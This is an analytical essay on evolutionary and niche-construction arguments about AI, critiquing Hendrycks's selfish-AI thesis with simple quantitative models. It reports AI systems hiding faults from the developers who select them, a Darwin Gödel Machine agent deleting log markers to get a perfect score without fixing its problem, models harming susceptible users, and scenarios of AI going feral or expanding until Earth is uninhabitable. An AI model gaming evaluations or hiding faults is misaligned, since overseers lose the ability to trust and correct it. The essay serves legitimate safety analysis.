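In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever their intentions. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reconstruct the argument in order to criticize it. It runs roughly as follows:

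1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Lewontin set out these conditions too.
2. AI systems meet the conditions, since there are many of them, they differ, and developers copy features of the successful ones.
3. Natural selection usually produces selfishness, because altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who return favors.
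4. Competition will lead companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems, even deceptive ones, and to hand them more and more decisions.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions, but they point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Paradigm cases involve many small variations that pass from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. Accidental mutation also hardly matters, since a computer can check a copied file for errors.

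Boudry and Friederich object mainly to the step from selection to selfishness, which they think holds only for blind selection. Breeders have made many dogs docile by rarely letting aggressive ones reproduce. This still meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, but biologists call it domestication because people decide which animals breed. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because developers decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich emphasize that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

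This is a good answer to the inference from Lewontin's conditions, but the claim about competition is harder to dismiss. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers cared about safety and airlines with poor records suffered. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but note that breeders managed without knowing any genetics, though sometimes with bad results such as poisonous potatoes.

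The comparison with airlines works best where buyers can see the harm and suffer from it. Everyone notices a crash, but a company may not notice that its AI agent hides mistakes, and the harm may fall on someone else. How much this matters depends on how often developers detect such faults. Suppose that a hidden fault makes a model 5% more successful with buyers, and that in each round of releases developers find and discard a share d of the models that have it. The fault spreads only if 1.05 × (1 − d) is greater than 1, so catching about 5% of the faulty models each round is enough to stop it. If the fault is undetectable, d is zero and the fault spreads.

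An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply holds for a system that hides in order to survive, but a model with no wish to survive can also learn to hide faults because training rewards approval. For instance, models trained on user feedback learned to behave harmfully only with susceptible users.

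Boudry and Friederich accept that natural selection could produce the selfish systems Hendrycks describes if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Even then, they add, very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

### Breeders whose standards change

Domestication is a dependable safeguard only if the breeders' standards do not depend on the animals. Niche construction therefore matters to the domestication reply to Hendrycks's argument, although the argument itself does not require AI systems to modify their environment. For example, when companies test new models on replayed conversations, earlier models may already have shaped the standard.

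An AI system can also interfere with the test itself. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code and the system keeps successful versions for later rounds. One version got a perfect score by removing the log markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use, without fixing the underlying problem.

If p is 0.6 but the evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model rewards variants for approaching some other value, the agent improves on the evaluator's measure just as fast as before, and generating more variants only takes it to the wrong behavior sooner. Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population, because the lineage that already behaves correctly outgrows the others, but this takes longest when the evaluator is only slightly wrong. If the evaluator aims for 0.55, the model's formulas imply that the population needs roughly 1,900 generations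 to remove 99% of the original loss, compared with 145 under selection alone.

The correction also requires a lineage that already behaves correctly and reproduces according to its real success. If developers discard every system that scores badly on their test, no such lineage survives, so the developers' control over selection can preserve mistakes as well as prevent them.

### Will environmental feedback override design?

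The boldest claim about environmental feedback in AI is substrate needs convergence. "Substrate" means an AI system's physical basis, such as its chips, power supply and factories. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of online posts, presents the theory that evolutionary pressure will gradually push artificial general intelligence toward expanding itself, until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. The theory concerns AI systems that form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, and it implies that the only way to be safe from them is not to build them.

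*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarizes, without endorsing, the argument that no system can foresee and correct all its effects on the world. Some uncorrected effects would favor the parts of the system that help it persist and grow. The control needed to suppress these selection pressures would always exceed the control available, so they would eventually override whatever goals the designers chose.

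The claim that control is incomplete is plausible, since AI systems already have effects that nobody planned. It is less clear that those effects favor expansion. For that, parts of the system would have to vary, and their survival would have to depend on how well they persist in the world rather than on whether a developer keeps them. A modified environment also does not guarantee an evolutionary response, as the herders without lactase persistence show. Selection for expansion is more plausible in the self-sufficient ecosystems that the theory is about, but nobody has built one.

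The crucial premise is that control must always fall short. Suppose that one harmful variant appears in each cycle, that existing ones multiply by 10%, and that a controller then removes 20% of them. Their number settles at about eight, so the controller never eliminates them but does keep them from taking over. The premise therefore holds only if harmful variants grow faster than any possible controller can remove them. Showing that some controllers fail would not establish this.

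A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* also objected that control should be easier for a superintelligent system because intelligence lets a system build and maintain protections. The author replied that the disagreement is probably about which failures matter. Proponents of the argument give the example of jet aircraft, whose engineers prevent most crashes but have done much less to control how aviation changes society. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that such wider effects are harder to control, not that controlling them is impossible.

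Biological evidence also suggests that escape from control is possible but not the usual outcome. Animals' bodies suppress cancer imperfectly, but most cancers die with their host. Rainey describes rare exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, where cancer cells spread between animals and have become independent evolving lineages.

Saying "eventually" also assumes that the risk of a fatal failure does not fall too quickly. If the chance is 0.1% every year, the chance of at least one fatal failure in 1,000 years is about 63%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total never exceeds about 18%. How quickly the risk will fall is an empirical question about future systems, and the argument needs evidence on it.

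### What developers can undo

Developers can restore a repository, filter a dataset or rewrite a prompt, whereas earthworms cannot return soil to an earlier state. Beaver dams also disappear without maintenance, so this is partly a difference in speed. But deciding to reverse a change before it decays has no close counterpart outside human activity.

Developers can undo only what they notice. A misleading instruction doesn't decay on its own, so it lasts until someone finds and deletes it, and copies make it harder to remove completely. Suppose that reviewers have a 5% chance each week of finding and deleting any given copy. A single copy has an even chance of being gone within about 14 weeks. With ten copies in separate projects, each found independently, it takes about a year to reach an even chance that all are gone.

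Ownership also limits which changes can be undone. A company can reset its own files, but not the web, its users' habits or a rival's model weights. Reversibility therefore weakens the analogy most for agents that work in private, well-documented settings, and least for models that learn from public text.

### Few models, and rivals as heirs

Population geneticists usually study how common each variant becomes among many individuals. Only a few companies develop leading AI models, and they release them at irregular intervals. Suppose that five companies each choose between two model designs, effectively by coin toss. At least four will choose one particular design 19% of the time. That result would therefore be poor evidence that AI-made changes to the environment favored the design, and companies' tendency to copy one another would weaken the evidence further.

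A company may run millions of copies of one model, but identical copies do not add variation. Larger populations of variants exist during development, when developers compare many versions, and among agents that users customize with different tools and instructions. These are better places to look for selection than the few well-known models.

Persistence should be measured in generations as well as in years. A web page that stays online for two years spans four retraining cycles if a company retrains its model every six months, but less than one if the company retrains every three years.

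A rival developer's model may inherit an environment modified by another developer's AI, just as worms may inherit soil worked by unrelated worms. The rival can also acquire the other model's traits by copying methods or published weights, which is less typical of animals. Boudry and Friederich note that genes also pass between unrelated lineages, commonly in bacteria and sometimes in plants and animals. The more AI developers copy from one another, the less useful a family tree of models becomes.

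### Planned changes

Evolution has no foresight, but niche construction can be planned, so the analogy does not fail just because AI systems and their developers plan many of their changes. Dairy farmers kept cows on purpose, though they did not plan the genetic change that followed. Likewise, a developer can deliberately reorganize its code for AI agents without intending to favor one company's next model.

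Breeders do intend to change selection, though, and they too have biological precedents. AI development involves both kinds of selection that Darwin distinguished in breeding: methodical selection, in which breeders aim for a trait, and unconscious selection, in which they change a breed by keeping the animals they like.

The difference becomes more serious if a system directs its own adaptation. In Lo and Zhao's model, the agent decides how many variants to try. If the penalty is 1 for each generation of learning and 0.05 for each variant, the total penalty is lowest with five variants when one attempt can close up to half the gap, and with nine when it can close nearly all of it. The agent doesn't search when attempts achieve very little. Worms do not weigh the benefits and drawbacks of extra mutations in this way. An AI system that also chose the tests for its successors would control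 both the variation and the selection, so biological niche construction would be a poor guide to what happened next.

### Matching the elements

Lo and Zhao match ten elements of their model to counterparts in biology and AI. For example, they match offspring in biology to modified agents in AI. None of the ten elements is an environment that AI systems have changed. The table below covers the elements that niche construction needs.

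| Biological element | AI counterpart | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | A model, or a model with its memory and tools | Depends on where one draws the boundary |
| Genes | Weights, and sometimes training data and code | Partial, since acquired traits also pass on |
| Mutation | Changes by developers or AI systems | Weak, since most changes are deliberate |
| Self-reproduction | None in ordinary deployment | Absent, because people decide what to copy |
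| Generation | A new release, retraining run or agent | Partial, since the length varies |
| Population | Versions under comparison, or rival products | Good in development, weak among leading models |
| Natural selection | Choices by developers and buyers | Closer to domestication |
| Constructor | A deployed model or agent, or people | Good |
| Modified environment | Code, web text, tests and users' habits | Good, but people can reverse some changes |
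| Recipient | Later systems, including rivals' | Good |
| Ecological inheritance | Changes that outlast a model and alter selection on later ones | Possible, but little direct evidence |
| Developmental niche | Training data, prompts and files | Good, and the most common case |
| Evolutionary response | A change in which variants developers keep | Clear in small learning systems, not in deployed ones |

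### What the vocabulary adds

Engineers already have simpler terms for much of this, such as "feedback loop" and "distribution shift" (a change in the data a model encounters). "Feedback loop" is enough to describe a fixed planner among its sensors, and biological terms could mislead readers into imagining that the planner has descendants or a drive to survive.

Biological terms are more useful when they suggest something to measure, such as whether an effect outlasts its cause. A developer could withdraw a model and check whether later models still differ because of the text it left behind. Engineers can describe such lasting effects without biology, and a forecaster who retrains on old attendance data has the same problem. The vocabulary mainly encourages people to ask how quickly changes to the environment fade and who encounters them in the meantime.

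The more distinctive prediction is that a change to the environment can affect selection on a trait other than the one that produced it. Suppose that coding agents tend to write long, complicated functions. As these accumulate, companies may come to prefer agents that are good at reading long functions. The agents' writing style would then have changed selection on their reading ability, just as the constructing gene changes selection on the recipient gene in the two-locus model. A researcher who looked for feedback only in writing style would miss this effect. Testing for it would require comparing several agents with different reading abilities on code written by agents and equivalent code written by people.

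Studies of incentives focus on changes that raise a system's score, but AI systems also have by-products that nobody rewarded. For example, a chatbot left a meme that its successor found, and an earlier Claude appeared in transcripts that affected a later one. The term "distribution shift" covers these by-products too, since it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Niche construction theory adds a biological example, the desert snails' soil, which shows that effects nobody selected for can matter a great deal. The theory does not predict that AI by-products will usually have large effects, so researchers still have to compare each affected system with one that did not encounter the by-product.
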